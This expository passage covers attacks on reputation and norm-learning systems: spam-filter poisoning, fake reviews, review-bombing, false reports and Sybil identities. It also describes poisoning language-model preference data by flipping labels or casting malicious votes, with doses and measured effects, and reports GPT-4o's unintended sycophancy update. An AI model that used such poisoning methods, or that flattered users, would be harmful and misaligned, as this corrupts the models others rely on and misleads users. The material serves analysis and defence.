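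Misleading examples with correct labels can also ruin a classifier. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by comparing the share of spam that contains it with the share of legitimate mail that does. This is the same formula as *A* / (*A* + *B*) above. They added junk emails full of ordinary words to the training data, correctly labeled as spam. When these made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack because the emails were very long. At 2% of messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

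A second version of the attack targeted particular emails, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attackers correctly guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed that email's classification in 60% of cases.

Attackers also do this outside the laboratory. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam".

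More recent work studies the preference data used to train language models, which consists of pairs of answers labelled to show which one people preferred. *SAFER* (2025) flipped between 0.5% and 5% of these labels, choosing pairs that mattered for safety. Reward models, which score a language model's answers, became much worse at judging safety when trained on this data. They still judged ordinary chat about as well as before, so a general quality check might miss the damage. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that attackers can often produce the same corrupted reward model with fewer flips than earlier methods used. Estimates of how many false signals an attack needs, including the 120 zaps above, may therefore be too high if the attacker chooses its targets well.

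### Votes that change a language model for everyone

Chatbot users can punish an answer with a thumbs-down. The vote is not public, but if the company trains on it, the resulting change in the model affects every user. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could exploit this. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on the answers but could not write the answers or access the training system.

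In the main experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them from an attacker who wanted the model to treat an invented animal as real. They then asked it questions with one true and one false option. It chose the false option 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version removed the model's earlier accuracy but did not make it consistently prefer the false option. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

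The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. In an experiment with fake financial news, the model chose the false option 34% of the time before any attack. After training on 100 malicious examples among 10,000 honest ones, it did so 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious examples all move the model toward the same answer, while honest feedback mostly concerns other topics and doesn't counteract them. The norm classifier has a similar weakness, since punishments of unrelated behaviour do little to show that green planters have broken no rule.

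The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. After an attack promoting insecure code, it wrote such code in 60% of its solutions, but the invented animal and the fake news had no effect on its open-ended answers at ordinary doses. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, only 16% of these answers contained the false claim. The main results come from KTO, which learns from individual upvotes and downvotes, but under DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the rates were about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable, though 11% is far below KTO's 51%.

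*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap when using DPO with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote in response to new prompts. It seems considerably easier to change which answer a model prefers than what it writes. The norm classifier would be more vulnerable than a model that writes text, because agents act directly on its yes-or-no predictions.

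User votes contributed to an unwanted change in OpenAI's widely used GPT-4o model, although no one seems to have intended it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. It began to withdraw the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and OpenAI said the update's changes had weakened the main reward signal, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

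### Raising the threshold

The simplest defence is to demand stronger evidence before the classifier's output counts as disapproval. A designer could go back to the unweighted loss, or keep the separate averages and raise the cutoff from 0.5 to, say, 0.75. But an attacker may also want to excuse a harmful behaviour. A free-rider can do this by zapping planters, which raises the average and makes free-riding stand out less. In the worked example, the two attacks would take these numbers of false sanctions:

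| Training rule | To outlaw green planting | To excuse free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Separate averages, cutoff 0.5 | 120 | 721 |
| Separate averages, cutoff 0.75 | 1,599 | 78 |
| Unweighted loss, cutoff 0.5 | 1,960 | 0 |

The higher cutoff prevents any single agent from carrying out the first attack but makes the second one easy. The unweighted loss is worse still, because agents punish free-riders only 10% of the time and the classifier would never predict disapproval of them. Punishers would then lose pseudoreward for every zap, and the group would not learn a rule that false sanctions could change.

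Nelson and colleagues found the same trade-off when they let the spam filter adjust its cutoffs to the data. The filter stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all real spam "unsure".

Another option is to discard the examples that could do the most harm if they were false. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) do this for DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They show that, for a simple class of models, flipping a pair's label shifts the training signal by a fixed amount that depends on how much the two answers differ. A defender can therefore rank the pairs before training and drop the most influential ones without knowing which labels are false. This limits the damage, but it also biases the model when nobody has attacked it. A crude version would work badly for the norm classifier because it would drop punishments first. In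 the worked example, one punishment carries about 35 times as much weight as one decision to hold back.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply. Suppose the classifier counted at most 20 sanctions from each agent against each kind of behaviour. Honest agents in the example would average 12.5 sanctions against free-riders, so most would stay under the limit, while an attacker would need six accomplices to outlaw green planting. This is probably the best trade-off among the available changes, though it would reduce the influence of the most diligent enforcers in a group where a few agents do most of the punishing. It also requires the classifier to use the accuser's name, and it fails if one party can create extra names.

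Spam filters have another defence that norm learners mostly lack. Nelson and colleagues tested each new email by training the filter with and without it, and rejected the email if it made the filter noticeably worse at classifying other messages. In a small trial, this caught every bulk attack email and rejected no ordinary spam, but it failed against the attack on particular emails. Bursztein similarly advises keeping a fixed set of examples that each new version of a filter must classify correctly before release. Both methods require someone to know the right answers. An email is spam or legitimate whatever the filter has learned, but in Vinitsky and colleagues' games a behaviour counts as a transgression only because the group has punished it. A designer could list behaviours that must stay permitted, including green planting, but the group could then never learn a useful norm against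 anything on the list.

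## False accusations and review-bombing

Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers treat every sanction as accurate, but a person reading an accusation can estimate how likely it is to be true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief from new evidence, calculates this probability from how common the offence is, how often people report the guilty, and how often they report the innocent.

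### How much a report proves

Suppose that a website has 10,000 sellers, that 1% of them are cheats, and that each seller has one customer. Customers report 80% of the cheats and, through error or malice, 2% of the honest sellers. That makes 80 reports against cheats and 198 against honest sellers, so a report implies guilt with a probability of 80/278, or 29%:

P(guilty | report) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.29

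Customers are 40 times as likely to report a cheating seller as an honest one, but most reports are still wrong because there are so many more honest sellers.

Now give each seller a second customer, who judges independently. Both customers report 64 of the cheats but only about four of the honest sellers, so two reports imply guilt with a probability of 94%. If the second customer just copies the first, the second report adds nothing. Onlookers often can't tell which of these happened, so they have to allow for some chance of copying:

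| Reports against the seller | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| One | 29% |
| Two, certainly independent | 94% |
| Two, with a 10% chance that the second accuser copies the first | 74% |
| Two, with a 50% chance of copying | 42% |
| Two, the second certainly copied | 29% |

Even a small chance that one report copies another matters a lot, because two independent mistakes about the same honest seller are rare. If that chance is 10%, most honest sellers with two reports against them are victims of one mistake and one copy.

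Deliberate attacks are worse than scattered mistakes. Suppose attackers pick 2% of the honest sellers and file two reports against each, from accounts that look unrelated. About 200 honest sellers now have two reports against them, compared with 64 cheats, so only 24% of sellers with two reports are cheats. Onlookers who don't know about the attack will still think the figure is 94%. Those who do know will have less reason to believe reports from honest customers, which helps the real cheats.

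The attacker can also choose what to allege, and false accusations of common offences are the easiest to believe. If 10% of sellers cheated instead of 1%, a single report would mean an 82% chance that the accused seller was guilty. Radkani and colleagues' experiment suggests that attackers also benefit from hiding any rivalry with the target.

The rate at which people report the innocent is the hardest of the three to measure, because a successful false report looks just like a true one. Researchers have mostly studied it indirectly, by asking who would gain from a false report and whether those people's rivals receive more of them.

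### Rivals and fake negative reviews

Two hotels on the same street compete for many of the same guests, so each can gain if the other looks bad. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared the reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized US cities on two websites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Faking a review was therefore much cheaper on TripAdvisor.

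For each hotel, the study subtracted the share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor, then checked whether this gap was wider for hotels with another hotel within half a kilometre. Neither comparison would be enough alone, because TripAdvisor reviewers were harsher in general (the average hotel had 3.52 stars there and 3.95 on Expedia) and hotels with close neighbours might simply be worse. A wider gap for hotels with neighbours would be harder to explain unless some neighbours were posting bad reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone can post.

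Compared with isolated hotels, the gap was 1.9 percentage points wider for hotels with a neighbour, and 4.7 points wider if that neighbour was an independent hotel with a small owner. For the average hotel, which had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, about 30 of them negative, 4.7 points is roughly six extra negative reviews. A neighbour that belonged to a company with several hotels reduced the gap by 2.5 points. Mayzlin and colleagues had predicted this, because a fake review helps only one hotel, while exposure can hurt all the hotels that a company owns. After an executive at an Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor posted a warning about that hotel and removed reviews from others in the same group.

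The method does not identify individual fake reviews, and it misses any faking that affects isolated hotels as much as those with neighbours. It also assumes that TripAdvisor and Expedia users feel the same way about a hotel's neighbours, which seems safe because few guests know who owns the hotel next door. The extra effect of an independent neighbour (1.7 of the 4.7 points) is less certain than the rest, as it was significant only at the 10% level.

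Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, found something similar among restaurants on Yelp. They used the roughly 16% of reviews that Yelp's software filtered out as suspicious as a proxy for fake ones. Restaurants were more likely to receive unfavourable fake reviews when they faced more competition, and more likely to commit review fraud themselves when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Because the filter makes mistakes, Luca and Zervas also examined businesses that a Yelp sting had caught soliciting fake reviews, and these data supported their main results.

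Sabotage is probably less common on Amazon. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) describes private Facebook groups where sellers buy reviews. The average group had about 16,000 members and received 568 requests a day from sellers. Most of these sellers wanted five-star reviews of their own products and refunded the reviewer's purchase afterwards. To buy a fake complaint about a competitor, a seller would have to cover the full price of the competitor's product. Customers put off by the complaint might also go to the many other sellers in the category, whereas a hotel with a single neighbour could expect to win more of the customers its neighbour lost.

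Language models have since made fake reviews much cheaper to write. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) uses a dataset of 13.8 million reviews from Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies. It compares the weeks before and after ten dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a model. The control group is "verified" reviews, which Trustpilot has linked to a confirmed purchase or experience and which are therefore harder to fake. After these dates, the share of one-star reviews among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models accounted for more of the change than price cuts did, and ratings fell furthest three to five days after a release or price cut.

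Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using the new models to attack competitors. This is plausible, but nobody observed who wrote the reviews. Genuine customers may have used a better chatbot to write complaints they had been putting off, and unhappy customers were already more common among unverified reviewers. The number of unverified reviews didn't rise significantly, and their wording didn't become noticeably more alike, although the researchers had expected machine-written reviews to have that effect. But Trustpilot filters out around 6% of reviews as fake, so the study could detect only what got through. If the filter catches fake praise better than fake complaints, that could also explain why only the complaints showed up.

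Experimenters can create the motive that field studies have to infer. In an experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), people stuffed and addressed envelopes, then assessed one another's output. When they were competing for a prize, they were more likely to sabotage each other's assessments, and they worked less hard because they expected others to sabotage theirs. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) had participants create pictures and review one another's work for exhibitions. More competition for the rewards made the reviews less fair and reduced agreement among reviewers. It also led to more innovative pictures, so an organiser might not want to eliminate competition.

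Occasionally someone traces review-bombing to a particular rival. In late 2023, Cait Corrain, whose first fantasy novel was due out the following May, used several fake accounts on the book site Goodreads to give other authors low ratings. The novelist Xiran Jay Zhao posted about this on December 5, then named Corrain and shared screenshots of ratings from the suspected accounts. Corrain initially blamed a friend and produced screenshots of a conversation with them, but had invented both. Two publishers and Corrain's agent cancelled their contracts with Corrain, who later apologised.

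A reader who saw low ratings from several Goodreads accounts had no obvious way to tell that one person controlled them all. Together, the ratings deserved about as much weight as a single rating from someone with a reason to lie. People exposed the scheme by looking at the accounts together and asking who benefited, which few readers would do when choosing a book.

### How much false ratings hurt

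False ratings do not always do damage. *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to disrupt criminal marketplaces, using an artificial market in which 392 people traded for 20 rounds. Each group had three sellers and four buyers. Sellers could advertise a high-quality good and deliver a poor one, and buyers rated them from 1 to 5 after each purchase. In some groups, each rating had a 20% chance of being replaced with a different, random one. These groups achieved about the same share of the possible gains from trade as groups with accurate ratings. Buyers tended to return to the seller they had just bought from, so they may have relied more on their own experience than on the ratings.

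Random errors are a weak form of slander because they affect every seller and sometimes raise a rating. Gallo and colleagues suggest that lowering only the best sellers' ratings might do more harm, but they didn't test this. Each condition also had only 14 groups, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. And someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city has no past dealings with it to rely on.

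Interfering with deliveries was far more effective. When 20% of purchases failed to arrive and nobody told the buyers why, the market achieved a 70% lower share of the possible gains. The value of the missing goods explained some of this drop, but a significant drop remained after adjusting for it. Buyers in these groups could honestly give a seller a bad rating for a failure that someone else had caused.

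In China's App Store, fake one-star reviews seem to have helped the apps they targeted. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, studied 40,570 apps that had reached the top 1,500 there between November 2018 and October 2019. They examined reviews that Apple later removed, using a language model to help identify the manipulated ones. Doubling an app's fake one-star reviews was associated with a rise of 68 places in the rankings within a week, compared with 82 places for fake five-star reviews.

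The proposed explanation is that users noticed the fake complaints and ignored them, while the extra reviews made the app more visible. The fake complaints did differ more in wording from genuine reviews than the fake praise did. But rivals may prefer to attack apps that are already climbing, which would produce a similar pattern even if the reviews had no effect. The boost was smaller for paid apps, where people presumably read reviews more carefully, and it turned negative after about a month as Apple removed the fake reviews. The finding may not apply where buyers look mainly at the average score, and a first negative rating did hurt sellers on eBay.

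### Review-bombing

A review bomb is a sudden wave of reviews from people who want to punish a product or business for something else. News reports also used the term for Corrain's ratings, but most review bombs come from many real people who are open about their anger. After the 2016 bombings in New York and New Jersey, people flooded the Yelp page of a restaurant in Elizabeth, New Jersey, because it belonged to the suspect's family. Many joked that its chicken was "the bomb". Yelp removed reviews by people who had no first-hand experience of it.

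In May 2019, players posted negative reviews of the game *Rocket League* on Steam, the leading online shop for PC games. Epic Games, which runs a competing shop, was buying the game's developer, and players worried that the game would become exclusive to Epic's shop. These players owned the game, so a check for first-hand experience wouldn't have excluded them.

The *Rocket League* reviews were good evidence that players disliked the sale to Epic, but poor evidence about whether the game was fun. In the Bayes example, the second report was such strong evidence because both customers had independently judged whether the seller cheated. The *Rocket League* reviewers may well have made up their minds independently too, but they were judging the sale. The score combined opinions of the sale with opinions of the game, so someone who assumed that thousands of strangers couldn't all be wrong could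 conclude that the game was bad, even if no reviewer lied about being angry.

Review-bombing by one person can be hard to distinguish from review-bombing by a crowd. In February 2020, the user score of the game *Kunai* on the review site Metacritic fell from 8.1 to 1.7 within a day. Its developers had no idea what they had done to offend people. They eventually discovered that a single user had registered many accounts with new email addresses, just to show that one person could review-bomb a game.

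Steam's operator, Valve, has tried to separate complaints about a game from complaints about everything else. Anyone who has played a game through Steam can review it, but the score counts only reviews from accounts that bought the game there. Steamworks' *User Reviews*, Valve's guide for developers, describes what happens to problematic reviews:

| Problem | What Steam does |
|---|---|
| A review breaks the rules, for example because its author used several accounts or took payment | Removes the review, which no longer counts toward the score |
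| A single review is off-topic | Shows the review to fewer people but still counts it |
| A wave of reviews is an off-topic review bomb | Marks the period and leaves its reviews out of the score |

In 2019, Valve announced that it would remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores. Gamereactor's *Valve removing offtopic review bombs from Steam scores* reports that Valve defined these as review bombs about something "unrelated to the likelihood that future purchasers will be happy". A wave of complaints about a new bug or a broken feature still counts toward a game's score. Valve's software looks for unusual activity across all games, and staff then investigate. Valve intervened 44 times in 2019.

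Valve's line between relevant and off-topic reviews is debatable. According to PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*, the policy treated complaints about copy protection and changes to licence agreements as off-topic, on the grounds that most players don't care about them. But some buyers do care, and copy protection can affect how a game runs. Steamworks also tells developers that reviews about their business practices are valid feedback. A review objecting to a company's conduct can therefore lower a game's score, but it may not count if thousands of customers post similar reviews in the same week.

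Ribeiro found, in a thesis on Steam, that people often express political and cultural grievances as consumer complaints, by asking for refunds or alleging fraud, so a review's wording doesn't always reveal its motive. Ribeiro also trained a program to detect review bombs from their timing, content and reviewers' behaviour. It achieved an F1 score of 0.67, where a perfect detector would score 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real incidents caught. The program would be useful for alerting staff, but it isn't accurate enough to remove reviews automatically.

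Excluding the whole period has the advantage of treating both sides alike. In 2020, one person used fake accounts to lower the Metacritic score of the game *AI: The Somnium Files*, and fans responded to the director's appeal for help by posting positive reviews. Metacritic removed the fake reviews but kept the fans' reviews, which for a while made the game the site's top-rated Nintendo Switch title ever.

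Steam's approach also discards honest reviews posted that week. A developer who had just released a bad update might benefit from an off-topic review bomb if Valve excluded the deserved criticism along with the off-topic reviews. Valve also doesn't always apply the policy evenly. In April 2019, after the fire at Notre-Dame, Ubisoft gave away *Assassin's Creed Unity*, which includes a model of the cathedral. Grateful players posted a burst of positive reviews on Steam, and Valve decided to count them.

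Valve tells developers on Steamworks that review bombs tend to die down after a few days and that it has seen no correlation between them and purchases. Valve has the sales data to know whether there is one, but it also has an interest in keeping developers calm.

### False reports to platforms

Anyone can read a published review, but a report of abuse usually goes to a platform's staff, who decide whether to delete content or suspend a user. If they believe a false report, they may penalize someone who did nothing wrong. Onlookers may see only that the platform removed the target's content, and they are likely to trust the platform more than they would have trusted the accuser.

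Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015), in *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, studied 10 million abuse reports from Yahoo Answers, a site where people answered each other's questions. Users could file unlimited reports with no penalty for being wrong, but human inspectors checked each report before deleting anything. Users who filed more reports also had more of them upheld, with a correlation of 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. Kayes and colleagues concluded that people were generally not abusing the system.

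That may be right, but a high correlation doesn't show that most reports were valid. If inspectors had upheld half of every user's reports, the correlation would have been 1. The high correlation shows that users' success rates didn't vary much, so it's unlikely that a large share of the heaviest reporters had all their reports rejected. It is little help in detecting organised groups whose reports succeeded, because the study counted a report as valid if the inspectors removed the content.

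The number of reports against a user didn't reliably indicate guilt either. Only about half of the 1% of users with the most reports were suspended, partly because prolific users attract more reports whatever they write. About 40% of suspended users had never been reported.

A smaller study, *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (Matias, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), suggests that the mix of reports can be very different elsewhere. In November 2014, Twitter allowed the campaign group Women, Action, and the Media to review harassment complaints and pass on the serious ones. The group received 811 reports in three weeks and counted 317 as genuine reports of harassment. It passed 161 cases to Twitter, which suspended, deleted or warned the account in 55% of them.

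The other 494 reports were not all false accusations. Some people used the form to insult the reviewers, and others pretended to be victims to waste the reviewers' time. But Matias and colleagues also describe people who filed false reports to silence or intimidate someone. The project received heavy press coverage during a bitter public dispute about sexism in video games, so it probably attracted more hostile reports than an ordinary complaints form would.

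Groups can also file reports together, which makes a complaint look better supported than it is. *Bonik Somiti* (2026) surveyed people who sell goods online in Bangladesh, and 36 sellers said buyers had manipulated their reputations. One seller had told a buyer that the products came from outside Dhaka, which the buyer took to mean abroad. The buyer and some friends then mass-reported the seller's page and posted fake negative reviews, and far fewer people saw the page afterwards. If the seller's account is accurate, the buyer's anger began with a misunderstanding, and the friends' reports added almost no information about the seller.

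Rivals can also do this with copyright complaints. US law encourages online services to remove material promptly when they receive a copyright notice, before any court has decided whether the complaint is justified. In November 2023, Google sued people it accused of sending thousands of fraudulent notices to get competitors' websites removed from its search results. Removal could hurt a business that depends on search traffic more than a bad review would, because potential customers would not see its site in the results.

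A platform's own records can't show how common this kind of abuse is. Suppose users file 800 true reports and 200 false ones. If inspectors uphold all the true reports and 150 of the false ones, the platform will record 95% of reports as valid, when only 80% are true. The recorded figure rises as more false reports fool the inspectors. Review sites have the same problem. Yelp's software filtered about 16% of restaurant reviews, Apple filtered roughly 10% of app reviews, and Trustpilot filters around 6%, but these figures depend on how strict each filter is as well as on how many fakes people submit. The hotel study avoids the problem because it doesn't classify individual reviews as real or fake, so it can detect the effect of fakes that fooled everybody. But it measures only how much more faking some hotels suffer than others, so it can't give a total.

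## One attacker with many identities

Two complaints from unrelated customers are much stronger evidence than one, so websites and markets often count the accounts that have complained. This works only if each account belongs to a different person. When opening an account takes a minute, one person can create many, known as Sybil identities, and file as many complaints as they like, as happened to the writers attacked on Goodreads.

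Requiring more complaints doesn't solve the problem. If a market raises its threshold for suspending a seller from five complaints to fifty, the attacker opens fifty accounts instead of five. The higher threshold mostly helps real cheats, since many of them will never have fifty victims who complain.

### Why accounts are hard to tell apart

The term "Sybil" comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur at Microsoft Research about networks of computers that do work for one another, such as storing files. These networks keep several copies of a file in case one computer is faulty or hostile. The copies offer no protection if a single computer has joined under several names and holds them all. Douceur asks how a member could tell, without a central authority, whether two names belong to the same computer.

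The member receives only messages, and one computer can send messages under two names. The only direct test is to demand work that one computer could not do alone. Suppose that anyone who wants an account must first solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop an hour. Douceur proves four results that limit what such tests can achieve:

- An attacker with more resources can pass more tests. Someone with the computing power of fifty laptops can open fifty accounts in the hour.
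- Everyone has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise, a single laptop can solve one puzzle after another and open any number of accounts.
- Vouching fails against a large enough group. If three existing members can vouch for a new one, an attacker who gets three accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.
- Members who test newcomers separately must also coordinate their timing. If 100 honest members run their tests at different times and five vouchers are enough, one laptop can present a different name to each group of five and end up with 20 accepted accounts.

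A website that lets people join whenever they like fails the second condition. The alternative is an authority that gives each person one identity. Some systems depend on such an authority without making this obvious. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses.

These proofs show that an attacker can get extra identities, but not that doing so is worth the cost. A puzzle that used a dollar's worth of electricity would still deter some attacks.

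### Rules that treat all identities alike

A designer who can't detect duplicate accounts can instead give more weight to accusers with a good reputation. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that this can't fully solve the problem as long as the rule treats all identities alike.

Their proof represents participants as points in a network. An arrow from one participant to another carries a number for how much the first trusts the second, and a reputation rule turns the whole network into a score for each participant. The result rests on these assumptions:

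- The rule is symmetric, which means that only the pattern of arrows matters. If two participants swapped all their arrows, they would also swap scores.
- The rule is not trivial, so in at least one network it ranks somebody above somebody else.
- The attacker can create any number of identities and choose how much they trust one another, but cannot create trust from honest participants.
- The network is a snapshot, so the rule can't take account of how long an identity has existed.

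The attacker succeeds if one of its identities catches up with somebody who used to rank above it.

In a network where Alice ranks above Mallory, Mallory can use fake accounts to build an exact copy of the entire network, including a fake Alice, with no arrows between the copy and the original. Swapping the two halves would leave the combined network's pattern unchanged, so a symmetric rule has to give the fake Alice the same score as the real one. Mallory now controls an identity that ranks level with Alice. If the system weights complaints by the accuser's reputation, a complaint from the fake Alice will count as much as one from the real Alice.

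The proof shows that every symmetric rule has a weakness. But this attack needs a fake account for every real participant, so using it against a particular rule could be expensive.

The solution is to give up symmetry. If Bob measures trust outward from himself, the copied network doesn't affect his scores, because no chain of arrows leads from him to the fake Alice. Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric rules resist Sybil attacks, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. But asymmetric rules don't provide a single neutral score. Either each onlooker sees a different score, or the designer has to decide whose view counts.

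### Whitewashing

New identities also allow whitewashing, in which people the group has punished return under a new name. This limits how much a negative score can hurt them. If new sellers start at 0, a seller with a score of −50 can get back to 0 by opening a new account, so the 50 points of disapproval have little effect.

Victims of slander can't always whitewash, or escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity. A restaurant with a fixed address and regular customers loses much more by changing its name than an anonymous seller does. Whitewashing also protects false accusers, who can abandon an account once people stop believing it.

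*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how free name changes affect cooperation. In its model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of every name. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

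If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous round. This fails when players can change their names freely, because a player can cheat in every round and come back each time as an apparently innocent newcomer.

One solution is for established players to cheat newcomers, who accept this until they have a record of their own. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points instead of 1. But if that player then takes a new name and meets an established player, they get −1 instead of 1, which outweighs the gain. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the player is likely to leave before the next round. However, established players also cheat honest newcomers.

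Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation in a large group where a few players are malicious or make mistakes. One alternative is to trust newcomers unless an established player has just cheated somebody. This works in theory, but a single vandal or typing error would set off a round of distrust.

They also describe an online support group for about 400 parents of critically ill or premature babies. After a supposed 15-year-old deceived its members for months, many stopped posting. The group began checking that members were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

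### Whitewashing in a market run by language models

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which language models played twelve buyers and twelve sellers for 50 rounds. In some runs, one dishonest party controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. It gave each a different writing style and advertised poor cars as better ones. A seller's reputation was the share of upvotes among its last ten votes. When a dishonest identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the simulation replaced that identity with a new one whose reputation started at 0.8.

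Buyers still avoided most of the bad cars. The dishonest party earned less than 5% of all revenue with three identities, and between 10% and 17% with nine, although it then controlled three-quarters of the sellers. Trade fell from roughly ten bids per round to six, perhaps partly because only three honest sellers were left.

The reputation scores remained useful despite the fresh starts, because honest sellers stayed close to 1 while the dishonest identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Buyers didn't use this difference consistently, but telling them to compare prices with the usual range and check reputations against descriptions cut the dishonest party's share of revenue by about 30% when it had six identities. Karten and colleagues also trained a small model to spot the dishonest sellers, which raised its detection rate from 88% to 92%.

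The experiment had only three runs per setting, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used as buyers. The simulation also swapped identities automatically, so the results don't show whether a model would try whitewashing on its own. New identities started with a better reputation than dishonest ones usually had, a kind of generosity to newcomers that Friedman and Resnick warn about. Karten and colleagues didn't test a lower starting score.

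### A public registry of AI agents

The best field data on Sybil reviewers come from ERC-8004, a standard for public registries where AI agents can register and receive ratings. An agent about to pay a stranger can look up the stranger's record. The ratings are stored on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company runs. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, from the launch of the registries in January and February 2026 until May 13. By then, 173,473 agents were registered.

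The software's only rule against cheating stops an agent's owner or operator from rating that agent. An owner can get around this by opening a new account and sending it enough money for the fee. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings include neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task as evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had not published a link to a description of what they do.

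| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues looked up which account had first sent money to each reviewer. They flagged reviewers whose money led back to the same source, directly or through other accounts. A shared source suggests that one party controls the reviewers, but doesn't prove it. A company that pays its customers' first fees would also link people who have never met. Some platforms similarly register identities and pass them on to others. An account associated with Nookplot, for example, registered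 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. If many flagged reviewers are independent, the table overstates how many agents lack valid feedback.

Reviewers' behavior is often more convincing evidence of a single attacker than the source of their money. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts were never active again. The operator funded them through a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain), and the flagging method excluded reviewers funded this way. The method therefore misses some groups, and it may also include innocent ones. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers submitted 21,863 ratings of only 312 agents, including 6,295 in their busiest 24 hours.

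There is much less evidence of slander. Among agents on Ethereum with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by 9 points, but this may not have been an attack. The 20 linked reviewers gave a score of 70 in 73% of their ratings, regardless of which agent they were rating, and this would lower the score of any agent with a higher average.

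### Moving an average with one rating

Slander would still be easy, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and a rating can be almost any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. The range is deliberately wide because the same field also records things like revenue in dollars and response times.

If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, they add up to *nm*. An attacker who wants to change the average to *t* with one more rating, *v\**, needs:

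(*nm* + *v\**) / (*n* + 1) = *t*

*v\** = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. To reduce the average to zero, the attacker submits one rating of 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,045. Reducing it to 90 instead takes a rating of about −15,275. If the average fell to zero, the agent would need almost 14,000 new ratings of 100 to get back to 90. The owner could also restore the average with one enormous positive rating from a new account, and the score would then depend mainly on who last manipulated it.

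At the median price, such a rating costs between $0.0027 and $0.055. The sums at stake are also small. On Base, the typical agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, though this is still 259 times the cost of the attack there.

The standard warns that averaging every rating invites Sybil attacks, and it requires users of its built-in summary to choose which reviewers to include. But Xiong and colleagues found that the systems meant to help with this choice by rating the reviewers do not exist yet.

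### Limits on ratings, and medians

Suppose the registry accepted only ratings from 0 to 100. An agent with ten ratings averaging 95 has 950 points in total. Three zeros would lower its average to 950/13, or 73.1, and a fourth would lower it to 950/14, or 67.9. Four accounts are therefore enough to push the average below 70.

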